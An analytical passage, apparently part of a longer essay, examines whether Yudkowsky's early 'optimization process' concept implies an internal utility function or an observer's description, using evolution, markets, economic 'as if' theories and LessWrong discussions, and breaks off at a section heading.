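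In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky gave an example of a bad explanation, the theory that a lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win on 28 October 2008. Suppose the lottery has 2²⁴ equally likely results, or about 16.8 million. If the observer puts the winning numbers at the top of the ranking after the draw, the lottery machine scores 24 bits of optimization power, much more than the factory got for its car. But it takes 24 bits to specify which numbers the lottery wanted, as many as it takes to report the draw, so the theory doesn't shorten the description. It also doesn't help predict the next draw. Yudkowsky would give this theory a very low prior probability and simpler desires a higher one.

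In the same post, Yudkowsky writes that an observer cannot always begin by assuming that a system has a fixed utility function, "or even any utility function at all". Since he is arguing that people should recognize intelligence "by observation rather than presumption", the more natural reading seems to be that some systems have no utility function that helps to predict them. The remark could also be evidence that he meant an internal component, because a system can lack a component, while anyone can make up a summary of its behavior.

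Later that September, commenters on *My Naturalistic Awakening* tried to find a counterexample. Roko had objected to equating minds with utility maximizers, and a commenter named Richard asked him to exhibit a mind that is not one. A mind that tries to bring about some condition X, Richard pointed out, is a utility maximizer that gives 1 to futures with X and 0 to the rest. Roko answered with a toy universe that has only two states, A and B, and a three-line program:

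1. Output A.
2. Output B.
3. Go back to line 1.

No assignment of utilities to A and B makes alternating between them better than every other sequence. If one has higher utility, the program should stay there. If they are equal, every sequence does equally well.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked why one couldn't give utility 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that he meant functions of single states of the universe. If a utility function can take in whole histories, he wrote, every agent is trivially a utility maximizer, and so is a rock, because one can give 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

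Roko was right about this, but his restriction to single states was hard to defend. Carl, another commenter, asked who had ever advocated it, since standard accounts use histories and even pleasure takes time to experience. Legg pointed to textbooks on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over time, and *How to determine your utility function* also uses histories. Under the history-based definition this community used, the claim that some utility function fits a system's behaviour is always true, so it gives no information about the system.

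Yudkowsky's criteria restore some content to the claim that a system maximizes utility. A utility function made to fit a rock must contain the rock's whole history, so it takes as long to state as the history itself. Legg's function is short, since "alternate" describes the whole sequence. But as with the coin that always lands heads, saying that the program prefers to alternate is no improvement on saying that it alternates.

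An observer can learn a little more by disturbing the program. Suppose it has produced A, B and A, and on the fourth step someone changes its B to an A. On the fifth step it still outputs A, because that is its next line. If its utility function rewarded every change of state, it should have output B. The A is consistent with a function that rewards A on odd steps and B on even steps, and another commenter in the thread had written down roughly this function. Both functions fit the outputs before the change, but the fifth step rules out the first function. The second is still only an observer's description, because the program contains no utilities and never checks the state of the universe.

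In classical mechanics, a quantity called the action identifies the path a system takes, and it is often smaller for that path than for any nearby one. A commenter on the October post asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent, since the planets' paths beat every alternative he could think of. The planets would score very highly if paths were ranked by their action. But an astronomer who already has equations that predict their positions gains nothing by attributing a preference for low action to the planets.

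### Later objections to the observer's role

Legg had a different complaint about the formula. A tiny target in an enormous space may be easy to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space may be nearly impossible to find. In the October comments, a commenter called Toby imagined a program that must output 10 million bits with no two neighbouring bits the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet Roko's three-line program would succeed if it printed 0 and 1 instead of A and B. Millions of times more strings are MP3 files of a pleasant song, so a program that composes one scores less, although its task is harder.

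Yudkowsky answered that people should distinguish the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power used to solve it and the intelligence of the solver. The alternating string looks easy because a human immediately sees the short program. A solver that had to guess whole strings, told only whether each guess was right, would find it extremely hard. He also conceded that for a single problem, naming a goal may not make the message much shorter than stating the output. In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant still thought the measure had little practical use. Another defended it, arguing that it already accounts for resources such as memory, because an AI without enough memory to finish its calculations achieves nothing.

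A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* questioned the choice of ranking, using Yudkowsky's example of a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position gives off a little waste heat, perhaps a single photon, which nobody cares about. The commenter asked whether a different mind would see a photon maximizer that had hit the switch by accident. The formula cannot rule out this reading. Message length can help if the person acts many times, because "saves the world" will predict more of their actions than "emits photons", but a single flick of the switch leaves little to compress.

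By 2023 readers were questioning whether a measure of this kind describes the world. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a participant called it "map-shaped", meaning that it depends on the observer's beliefs, and "behaviorist", because it is based only on which outcome a system reaches, not how. Suppose one button produces the best possible world by your ranking and the button beside it produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, though both are equally easy to press. An observer can try to correct for this with more realistic default probabilities, but the participant thought finding the right ones is most of the problem.

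Another participant, Garrett, objected that if you knew everything, nothing would surprise you, so nothing would count as an optimizer. A defender of the measure replied that it depends on how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, which you can work out even when you know there is one. This seems a good answer to the point about surprise, but it still leaves the ranking to the observer. In the same discussion, someone imagined a ball that rolls downhill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. An observer could turn these frequencies into a utility function, but using it to measure the ball's optimization power would be circular.

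*The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization in physical terms, without mentioning preferences. An optimizing system is a process in which some part of the universe moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. A marble in a bowl seems to meet this definition, since it settles at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there after a nudge. Yudkowsky had used a similar test in 2008, when he told Legg that he would "bother to describe" something as an optimization process depending on whether it reaches the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. His wording left the judgment to the person giving the description, whereas the 2020 definition makes optimization a property of the physical system.

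Neither version requires a utility function inside the system, which is a drawback for some later questions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), found it hard to say how likely training a machine-learning model is to produce an optimizer without knowing what an optimizer looks like internally. Training rewards certain behaviour, but it also favours some internal structures over others. The 2008 measure would give the same score to a model that searches for good actions and to one that has memorized them, if both reach the same results.

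## Evolution: a process without a utility function

The best single sentence supporting the external reading is Yudkowsky's statement that "Neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions". It appears in *Optimization and the Singularity*, a June 2008 post that later editions call *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Just before it, he described intelligence and natural selection as special cases of optimization, which hit very small targets "defined by implicit preferences". In natural selection, the preference is for more efficient replicators. So he called evolution an optimization process and, in the same paragraph, denied that it has a consistent utility function.

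The rest of the sentence supports the external reading less. Yudkowsky continued that because evolution and humans lack consistent utility functions, viewing them as optimization processes "is understood to be an approximation". This view captures the sort of work they do without claiming that they do it perfectly. But if "optimization process" had nothing to do with utility functions, lacking one wouldn't make the description approximate. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have had in mind an exact case, a process with a consistent utility function, that evolution and humans only approximate. He didn't say here whether an AI would be such a case.

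The exact case could still be an observer's model. Someone might fit a consistent utility function to evolution, find that it fits badly in places, and call the result an approximation. The exact case could also be an ideal. In a September 2008 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky compared optimization with expected utility as a concept that "describes the ideal you're trying to approximate with other measures". The June sentence is therefore about equally consistent with an external description and a design ideal.

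### A preference that nothing represents

Suppose 1,000 moths in a population of 100,000 carry a gene for slightly darker wings. Birds overlook darker moths a little more often on the local tree bark, so carriers leave on average 3% more surviving offspring than the others. If we ignore sexual reproduction, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3% each generation.

| Generation | Ratio of carriers to others | Share of carriers |
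|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 100 | 19 to 99 | 16% |
| 200 | 369 to 99 | 79% |
| 300 | 7,098 to 99 | 98.6% |

An observer can summarize the table by saying that selection prefers darker wings. This preference is implicit, because nothing in the wood ranks the two colours. The birds are looking for food, and the gene affects a pigment. A biologist gets the ratio of 1.03 by counting moths. Unlike the value of a knight in the chess program, the ratio isn't stored anywhere, so nobody can change it directly. To reverse the preference, someone would have to change the bark or the birds.

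To find the preference, though, an observer has to know something about why the carriers of a trait did better, not just count the survivors. If a falling branch scares off a bird and saves a pale moth, this doesn't show that selection favours pale wings. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, warned against equating natural selection with mere differences in reproduction, since those differences have to result from differences in design. He also cited the biologist Alan Grafen's point that fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to have.

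Chance also matters a great deal when a gene is new. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, from November 2007, Yudkowsky gave two standard formulas for a gene with advantage *s* in a population of size *N*:

Probability that the gene spreads to everyone = 2*s*

Generations this takes, if it happens = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

With a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, the gene has a 6% chance of spreading, which would take about 768 generations. (The first formula is an approximation for small advantages and very large populations. A commenter's more exact formula in *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives about 5.8%.) The other 94% of the time, the population loses a gene that selection favors. Yudkowsky stressed that nobody watches the gene pool, notices a promising gene and hands it out to everyone.

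The odds are far worse for a gene that gives a 5% advantage only when a second gene is present. In Yudkowsky's example, 1% of the population has the second gene, and the first has a 0.1% chance of spreading, because selection can't preserve it until the second is common.

### What the posts grant and deny

Yudkowsky wrote most of his posts on evolution in November 2007, seven months before the June sentence. He began with *An Alien God* (Yudkowsky, 2007), where he denied that any outside force decides which genes deserve to spread. There is "just cause and effect, starting from the genes themselves". Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death would not make their genes spread any less, but there is no one who could be persuaded to arrange it.

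He also denied that nature has a single purpose. Nobody designs a toaster with one part to send electricity to the coils and another to prevent this, yet foxes are well built for catching rabbits and rabbits for escaping foxes. Yudkowsky concluded that there are as many evolutions as there are reproducing populations. So an observer who attributes preferences to evolution needs a separate ranking for each population. But he granted that selection is not random, and that a small correlation between a gene and reproduction becomes very powerful over millions of years. He already called evolution an optimization process in this post.

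Yudkowsky granted considerably more in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007), where he attributed an implicit belief to DNA. A squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring months later, after it has digested the nut, stored fat, survived the winter and mated. Squirrels can't imagine this chain, but those whose brains reward them for eating calories leave more descendants, so selection builds the reward into them. In Yudkowsky's words, the DNA then "embodies the implicit belief that calories lead to reproduction".

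The important difference is that selection depends on actual consequences, while planning depends on imagined ones. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the right one of two keys when it opens the first of five transparent boxes, each containing the key to the next, with food in the last. To choose, they have to work backwards from the food. Selection never does this, because it depends on what actually happened to earlier squirrels, a process that Yudkowsky said took millions of years and billions of dead bodies.

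One commenter mocked the idea of implicit belief by suggesting that universities appoint bricks as professors of physics, since a falling brick obeys the laws of curved spacetime without a brain. He had a point, because "implicit belief" could describe anything that behaves lawfully. But the squirrel's reward system would have evolved differently if calories had not helped the squirrel's ancestors to reproduce. Unlike a brick, which can't be wrong about gravity, the reward system can also mislead the squirrel when conditions change.

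Two of the posts attribute a utility function to evolution outright. *Fake Optimization Criteria* (Yudkowsky, 2007) looks for a pure reasoner "of known utility function", whose conclusions can be compared with the excuses people make for their own policies. The post proposes natural selection, but adds that it isn't smart enough to maximize its criterion. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the evolution of human motives as "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

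These phrases contradict the June sentence if "utility function" has the same meaning throughout. Yudkowsky had explained only days earlier that nothing in evolution decides anything, so he must have meant the criterion a biologist would write down, not a part of the process that assigns values. That makes the two November posts better evidence for the external reading than the famous denial, because in them he uses "utility function" for something he knew was not inside the process. The evidence is still limited, because he was also calling evolution a "blind idiot god" at the time, which suggests he wasn't choosing technical terms with care.

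*Anthropomorphic Optimism*, from August 2008, discusses a mistake about what selection favours. V. C. Wynne-Edwards and other biologists had expected predators to limit their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Yudkowsky thought they had come up with a solution that appealed to them and then argued that selection would reach it too. According to *Fake Optimization Criteria*, selecting for small populations in the laboratory produced cannibalism instead. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky accepted that evolution searches for solutions but denied that it ranks them as a person would.

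### What selection favours and what organisms pursue

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (November 2007) takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. In the passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they argue that natural selection can only leave an organism with traits that worked for its ancestors, because it cannot "see" an individual organism in a specific situation and adjust its behaviour to suit.

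The standard example is human taste, which still responds to calories as if they were scarce, as they were for our ancestors. If taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, a person with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to enjoy lettuce and lose interest in cheeseburgers. An observer might therefore write down two different utility functions, one for what selection favours, roughly the number of copies of a gene in later generations, and one for what the organism pursues, such as sugar, sex and the company of its children. Humans use contraception, which lets them pursue sex but reduces the number of gene copies they pass on.

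Some of Deep Blue's instructions calculate the value of a chess position, so the program responds to a new position by evaluating it. Nothing in a tongue calculates future descendants. This difference answers the objection that the contrast confuses two levels of explanation, and that an organism might maximize fitness by executing its adaptations just as Deep Blue maximizes the value of its positions by executing instructions. An observer a hundred thousand years ago could have predicted people's diet quite well by treating them as fitness-maximizers, but the same method would fail completely in a modern supermarket.

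Yudkowsky did not think organisms had to be this way. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagined a creature that knows how reproduction works and "has a utility function that values reproduction". It would need no separate appetite, since it would eat in order to reproduce, and it would give up sweets once they became harmful. The utility function here is plainly a component of the creature. Later in the post, he used the same term for evolution's criterion without noting the difference.

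### Circles and gambles

Yudkowsky's September 2008 post supplies a case in which evolution's preferences are inconsistent. Allele A beats allele B, B beats C, and C beats A. (Alleles are alternative versions of a gene.) A population that begins with B goes through the following steps:

1. A appears and replaces B.
2. C appears and replaces A.
3. B appears again and replaces C.

After perhaps thousands of generations, the population is back where it started. No utility function over the three alleles can describe this cycle, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A. Yudkowsky concluded that "you can't interpret the system as performing optimization" while it repeats this cycle.

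Such a circle can't occur if each allele has a fixed fitness. If A leaves 3% more offspring than B, and B leaves 3% more than C, then A must leave about 6% more than C. For a circle to occur, an allele's advantage has to depend on which rivals are common. In *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies* (1996), Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported this pattern in a Californian lizard. Aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, who guard their mates. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak past the orange males, but the blue males catch them.

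A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that choosing in a circle is always inconsistent, since someone whose jailer offers a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. Yudkowsky had made an exception for something like this, where the states along the way are valuable in themselves. With the lizards, too, an observer could remove the contradiction by ranking combinations of a throat colour and a mix of rivals. But that ranking would add little to the observation that each colour spreads when the rivals it beats are common.

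In this example, Yudkowsky withdraws the word "optimization" when the ranking breaks down. A process doesn't need a utility function to count as an optimization process, but its preferences do need to be reasonably consistent. He withdraws the word only for the circling, because the lizard's eye is still a very improbable structure that selection built.

Gambles cause a different problem, which Yudkowsky did not discuss. An annual plant might come in two types, steady and risky. A steady plant leaves an average of 1.05 surviving offspring a year. A risky plant averages 2 in wet conditions and 0.5 in dry ones, and the two are equally likely, so its overall average is 1.25.

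- If all the plants share the same weather, one wet year and one dry year multiply the number of risky plants by 2 × 0.5 = 1. After ten of each, the risky type has not grown at all, while the steady type has multiplied by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65.
- If half the plants find a wet spot every year and half a dry one, the risky type grows by 25% a year and soon outnumbers the steady type.

A single plant faces the same gamble in both cases, yet selection favours the steady type in the first and the risky type in the second. A utility function that depends only on how many offspring a plant leaves can't fit both cases, so the observer has to include what happens to the other plants.

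### The dispute among biologists

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) attacked the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best available solution to some problem. The spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of a Venetian church. Artists filled them beautifully, but they exist only because a dome on arches leaves them there. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's purpose fails, biologists simply look for another. Hanson's worry about explaining any behaviour by some set of preferences is much the same.

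John Maynard Smith had already answered earlier criticism of this kind in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). A biologist who builds an optimization model has to state which designs are possible, what quantity selection is supposed to increase and how offspring inherit the trait. If the animals don't behave as the model predicts, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Maynard Smith used optimization to discover how a particular trait evolved, and he did not think such tests could show whether nature optimizes in general. His position is therefore close to the external reading.

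Most of Gould and Lewontin's criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's usage, because he didn't claim that evolution finds the best design. He called his Toyota Corolla optimized but not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. Their point about by-products is harder to avoid, because an observer who infers preferences from finished organisms may attribute to selection a preference for a trait that was only a by-product of another.

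Selection can also reduce a population's average fitness, the quantity one might have expected it to maximize. Suppose sharing fish leave 1 + 0.5*p* offspring each, where *p* is the proportion of sharers, and selfish fish leave 1.1 + 0.5*p*. The selfish fish always leave slightly more offspring, so they take over. As they do, the average falls steadily from 1.5 offspring, when everyone shares, to 1.1, when nobody does.

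In *The Formal Darwinism Project* (2007), Grafen tried to specify what is correct in the idea of maximization by connecting the equations for changing gene frequencies with a picture of each organism as choosing the action that maximizes its fitness. Roughly, if every organism is already doing the best it can, selection should produce no further change. The selfish fish fit this picture because none would gain by sharing. Grafen's account treats the organism as the maximizer and selection as the process that makes it look like one.

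Samir Okasha (2018), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, distinguished this way of thinking from treating selection itself as an agent that chooses among designs. He found the first easier to justify, provided that an organism's traits work together towards one end. Yudkowsky, by contrast, denied that organisms maximize fitness and attributed optimization to selection. If Okasha is right, Yudkowsky's main example of an optimization process without a mind is one of the less secure cases of optimization in biology. This would weaken the example as biology, but it wouldn't change what Yudkowsky meant by it.

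### A model for AI or a contrast?

Yudkowsky mostly used evolution as a contrast when he discussed how an AI would work. In *Evolutions Are Stupid*, he warned human designers not to imitate it, because nobody should make random changes to a plan and wait 768 rounds to adopt a 3% improvement. In the June 2008 post, he made the contrast more detailed by noting that selection acts on genes, but genes do not improve selection, with rare exceptions such as the invention of sex. Human brains invent science but have not redesigned themselves. An AI that could rewrite its own code would also improve its ability to improve itself, and Yudkowsky thought this would break with the history of life.

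Yudkowsky did use evolution as evidence about results. Some people suggested that each small improvement in an AI might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answered that roughly constant selection on our ancestors had produced humans without exponentially more time for each step. But he called this analogical reasoning, good at best for qualitative predictions. *Fake Optimization Criteria* uses evolution as a practice case, arguing that a person who can't predict what follows from a single criterion such as genetic fitness has little hope of predicting what follows from a complicated human morality.

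Later writers extended the comparison to machine learning, likening selection to the training procedure. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, called evolution a bad analogy for how AIs gain abilities. He argued that animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes but lose all of it when they die, and that selection then changes the next generation's traits only slightly.

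In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution never gave humans an explicit desire for genetic fitness, and answered that it can't rewrite a whole design at once. He wrote that a human engineer who had just invented a creature capable of planning would have stated the goal explicitly and let the creature plan how to achieve it. Since engineers design AIs, evolution's lack of a utility function is poor evidence that he expected an AI to lack one.

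## Markets and economies: a disputed case

In the early texts, Yudkowsky comes closest to calling an economy an optimization process in a comment under *Optimization*, his September 2008 post on LessWrong. A reader named Will had pointed out that a car depends on more than the person who builds it. He thought he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would manage only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of his two reasons, along with natural selection, for writing "optimization processes" rather than "optimizer". He wrote that "it takes an economy and a history of science" to produce a nuclear power plant.

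He may have meant that an economy is itself an optimization process, but he more probably meant that the process behind a power plant includes the engineers' suppliers and several generations of physicists as well as the engineers. The same list includes a history of science, which is a record of what many minds did, not another kind of process. He also didn't say what an economy would be optimizing.

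### Firms, selection and design

People in these circles were comparing markets to search procedures before they had the term "optimization process". On the extropians list in September 1999, Matt Gingell asked whether free-market economics could be "modeled as a hill-climb optimizing wealth". The words "modeled as" make this openly an outside description. A hill climb is a search that keeps taking small steps upwards, so it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, answered that free markets clearly fall short of the best result. He argued that one car maker could build every model that three were then building and spend much less on advertising, if it could keep its workers as productive as competition made them. His objection doesn't settle the question, since a process can optimize without reaching the optimum.

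Companies also came up in the earliest known exchange that contains "optimization process". In January 2004 Metzger told Yudkowsky that evolution needs no genes, because companies, societies and investment strategies evolve too. Yudkowsky took this up again on 17 November 2007 in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which opens with a remark of Metzger's from the same exchange. He accepted that incompetent companies go bankrupt but denied that this amounts to much evolution. His main tool was an equation named after George Price:

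change in the average characteristic = cov(relative fitness, characteristic)

The covariance is large when firms that differ in some characteristic also differ in how many successors they leave. Suppose half the firms in a trade keep 20 days' stock and half keep 40, so the average is 30. The firms with less stock leave 1.2 successors on average, and the others leave 0.8.

- If successors copy their parents exactly, the average falls to (1.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40) / 2 = 28 days.
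- If successors keep only half of their parent's difference from 30, they hold 25 or 35 days of stock, and the average falls only to 29.

With copying that poor, far less faithful than DNA's, a founder's ten-day difference shrinks to about 0.6 of a day after four generations. Yudkowsky thought real companies copied themselves roughly this poorly, since much of a company's character comes from its senior officers and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission".

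He concluded that the complex features of companies come mainly from human intelligence. People propose plans that would take a thousand bits to specify, and bankruptcy adds a handful more by selecting among them. If seven in eight new firms fail, for example, survival adds three bits, enough to pick one plan out of eight but not to write one. On this account, most of the optimization in an economy happens in people's minds. The post covers firms rather than prices and trade, and he doesn't say in it whether a market is an optimization process.

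Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky calls the economy an optimization process in the opening posts of their late 2008 debate, though it would have been a natural place to do so. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He doubted that this could happen, because most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which is close to Will's point about the car. In these posts, he and Yudkowsky discuss competitors, information leaks and shared standards.

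### The LessWrong thread of January 2011

On 8 January 2011, a LessWrong user asked the question directly in a post titled *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* (the spelling is original). The user's account no longer exists, but a commenter quotes the post as Konkvistador's. Konkvistador assumed most members agreed that human intelligence and evolution were optimization processes and that others might exist, but was unsure about markets and at first inclined to say no. So seven years after the first recorded use of the term, markets were still not one of its standard examples.

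One argument against counting a market as a separate optimization process is that it may just be human intelligence organized in a certain way. Konkvistador replied that one optimization process can use another at a lower level and still be a different process. Gwern Branwen's later essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats such nesting as common, with a slow outer process like a market checking the results of faster ones inside it. But Konkvistador wondered whether a separate process should be able to run without the other. Evolution can run without intelligence, and a market of simple, selfish agents might too, though Konkvistador admitted not knowing enough about market simulations to be sure.

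A commenter rejected this condition, arguing that we wouldn't want to call something a market unless its parts had something like preferences and a budget. Yet the market as a whole produces "highly nonrandom outcomes", which no single trader produces. The commenter also argued that markets are not a special case of evolution, because evolutionary theory deals with things that replicate, while economics deals with agents that trade.

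As evidence, the commenter cited an economic theorem that if traders have well-behaved utility functions and perfect information, trade leads to a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If Ann has two loaves and Ben has two cheeses, and each would rather have one of each, trading one loaf for one cheese takes them to such a result. The commenter called the theorem's assumptions "ludicrously unrealistic" for markets made of humans. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart (2003), in *Applicability of Markets to Global Scheduling in Grids*, had made a similar complaint about computer scientists who relied on this theory when they proposed using markets to divide work between machines.

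Another participant asked what markets maximize. Pareto optimality doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't rank all outcomes. If Ann and Ben both want as much bread as possible, a nine-to-one split of ten loaves and an equal split are both Pareto-optimal, and the criterion doesn't rank one above the other. So an observer can't apply Yudkowsky's measure in bits to a market without adding a ranking of outcomes.

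Economists have a way to assign a utility function to a market. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of everybody's utilities. The weights depend on what each person owned at the start. An economist could work them out afterwards, but no trader knows or uses them. This weighted sum is a good candidate for the market's utility function, if a market has one at all, and it is purely an observer's summary.

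The remaining replies had little in common. One said that markets count because they set prices, which is not how a human mind values things. Another said that solving a problem and learning from the past was enough. One commenter noticed that people were using several different criteria and suggested that they stop using the term and say what they meant by it.

Someone also mentioned Eric Baum, a computer scientist who had built AI programs as small economies. In his best-known system, simple agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own action brings, so agents that contribute to success grow rich and the others go broke. Such a program is a kind of artificial mind in which no single component scores outcomes for the whole. Early writers who equated AI with a utility maximizer therefore had at least one alternative design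 available.

### Water running downhill

Most of the thread was not about markets. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, claimed that the whole world is an optimization process, including water running downhill. When someone asked what the water optimizes, he answered "entropy". He argued that the microscopic laws of physics would equally allow water to run uphill, and that it runs down for statistical reasons.

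A commenter called shadow replied that in a real optimization problem the objective comes before the solution, but Tyler was watching something happen and then attaching an objective to it. By that method, shadow argued, an observer who sees world production rising could claim that the economy optimizes output, which would be "just a candidate story, not fact". Tyler answered that optimization processes often miss the best outcome, and that physicists had been publishing on entropy maximization for decades.

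A third commenter agreed with shadow about the method but didn't think it was disreputable. Biologists work out fitness by counting who survives and reproduces, and economists work out preferences by watching people choose. These attributions are still useful when an observer fits them to earlier generations or choices and uses them to predict later ones.

The same commenter nevertheless refused to count the water as an optimization process, because it lacks "retargetability". If the environment changes, natural selection will push a population in a different direction by the same mechanism, and a person trained to have different tastes will use the same kind of reasoning to choose different actions. But it is hard to see how anyone could change what "downhill" means for water. The commenter would count iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, since someone could move the magnets.

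Tyler objected that water can be retargeted too. If you shape a surface to match any function of two variables and pour water on it, the water will run to the low points. He also complained that the commenter had invented the requirement and could cite nobody else for it. That complaint is weak, because people were trying to work out what their own term meant. His point about surfaces is better, because a landscape gardener who digs a new channel does change where the water goes, and it isn't obvious why moving magnets should count as retargeting and digging shouldn't.

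A later discussion, *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, contains a useful test. One participant supposed that we naively call gravity an optimization process for collecting water in a basement, then watch gravity at work in many other places and keep only the goals it serves in all of them. This immediately rules out collecting water in the basement as a goal. However, a participant in *Seq Rerun Optimization*, a thread from August 2012, objected that if we only count states, refrigerators and oil refineries qualify as powerful optimizers, which didn't seem to be what Yudkowsky had in mind.

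Markets pass the retargeting test fairly easily. If people lose interest in sugar, or a government taxes it, farmers and shops will change what they grow and stock, through the same buying and selling as before. But the test only requires that something settles the target and that changing it changes the result, as with the required city in the Outcome Pump. A market can therefore pass even if the market as a whole has no utility function inside it.

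Another commenter in the 2011 thread, apparently ata, came close to stating the outside reading. The commenter said that an optimization process, in LessWrong's sense, need not maximize an explicitly defined utility function, because the function "can be implicit in its structure or behaviour". This is good evidence of how one member understood the term in 2011, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky meant in 2004 or 2008. The word "structure" could also refer to something inside the process that an engineer could find.

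### "As if" maximization in economics

Economists had argued about a similar question sixty years earlier. Critics said that real business owners don't calculate how to maximize profits. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that they don't have to. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where there will still be traffic later. If somebody moves the petrol stations to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, although no traveller has changed route. Alchian had described a process that can be retargeted even though its members aren't aiming at the target.

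Alchian also had an answer to the problem of inheritance that Yudkowsky would raise in 2007, which is that companies imitate successful companies, including ones they have no connection with. Yudkowsky considered only what a company passes on to its spin-offs, so he probably underestimated how much selection among companies can accumulate, though he could still say that human brains do the imitating.

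Milton Friedman made "as if" reasoning famous in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). In his example, the leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the assumption helps us predict where they'll be denser. Friedman thought economists could treat firms as profit maximizers in the same way, partly because firms that stray too far from maximizing go out of business. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later tested that argument with a mathematical model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. They found that selection can favour profit maximizers without making the economy as a whole efficient, and that it may not even favour them once firms can grow by attracting investors.

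Gary Becker (1962), in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, went further with an argument that doesn't rely on selection. In a simplified version, 1,000 shoppers each have $12 to spend on apples and bread, and a loaf costs $1. Every shopper divides the money at random, with all divisions equally likely, so on average they spend $6 each on apples.

| Price of an apple | Average apples per shopper | Apples sold |
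|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 | about 6,000 |
| $2 | 3 | about 3,000 |
| $3 | 2 | about 2,000 |

Sales fall as the price rises, as the textbooks predict, but only because the budget is limited. The shoppers have no preferences. An economist could still fit a utility function to the average shopper: the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. When apples cost $2, three apples and six loaves score 18, while two apples and eight loaves score 16, as do four apples and four loaves. The function fits average purchases at every price in the table, but it describes individual shoppers badly, and none of them uses it to choose.

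Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, ran the kind of simulation that Konkvistador was unsure about. Their computer traders made random bids and offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss, and still captured nearly all the available gains from trade. This also counts against the commenter's view that a market's parts must be trying to satisfy preferences. However, the rule gives each trader a limit price, which is a very minimal preference.

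The early texts show no sign of drawing on any of this. *No Evolutions* covers Alchian's subject without mentioning him, and nobody in the 2011 thread mentions Alchian, Friedman or Becker. The closest the thread comes is the term "revealed preference", which economists use for a preference inferred from choices. Hanson must have known the "as if" literature, and his comment there about explaining any behaviour by some set of preferences would fit into it, but he didn't cite it. Yudkowsky's test for calling something an optimizer came from message lengths. He and Friedman both judged such descriptions by their predictions, but they seem to have arrived at this approach separately.

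Premise 1 of the argument is that the early texts call evolution, markets and minds optimization processes. The only support for including markets is an ambiguous remark by Yudkowsky in 2008 and a 2011 thread in which other people disagreed, so the premise is safer without them. Leaving markets out weakens the argument little, because evolution is already an example of a process with no utility function written into it. Evolution is also the better example, because someone who believes that an optimizer needs preferences somewhere inside it can point to the traders in a human market, who have preferences of their own.

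## Human minds: utility worked out from decisions

Traders in a human market have preferences, but Yudkowsky denied that they have utility functions. "Humans aren't expected utility maximizers", he wrote to SL4 on 12 June 2004, adding that people don't run on expected utility at all. On his account, an observer can work out a utility function from a person's decisions, but this is only one way of summarizing what the person does. The early texts contain no plainer statement of the external reading for humans. Yudkowsky wrote it four years before his better-known sentence about evolution and humans.

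Michael Roy Ames thought of collective volition as data that a Friendly AI would use to find out what people want. In his reply, Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because of where utility functions come from. He wrote that expected utility was originally attractive because it could summarize any set of decisions that obeyed certain consistency axioms. In the original mathematics, "wanting is deduced from deciding, not the other way around".

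### From choices to numbers

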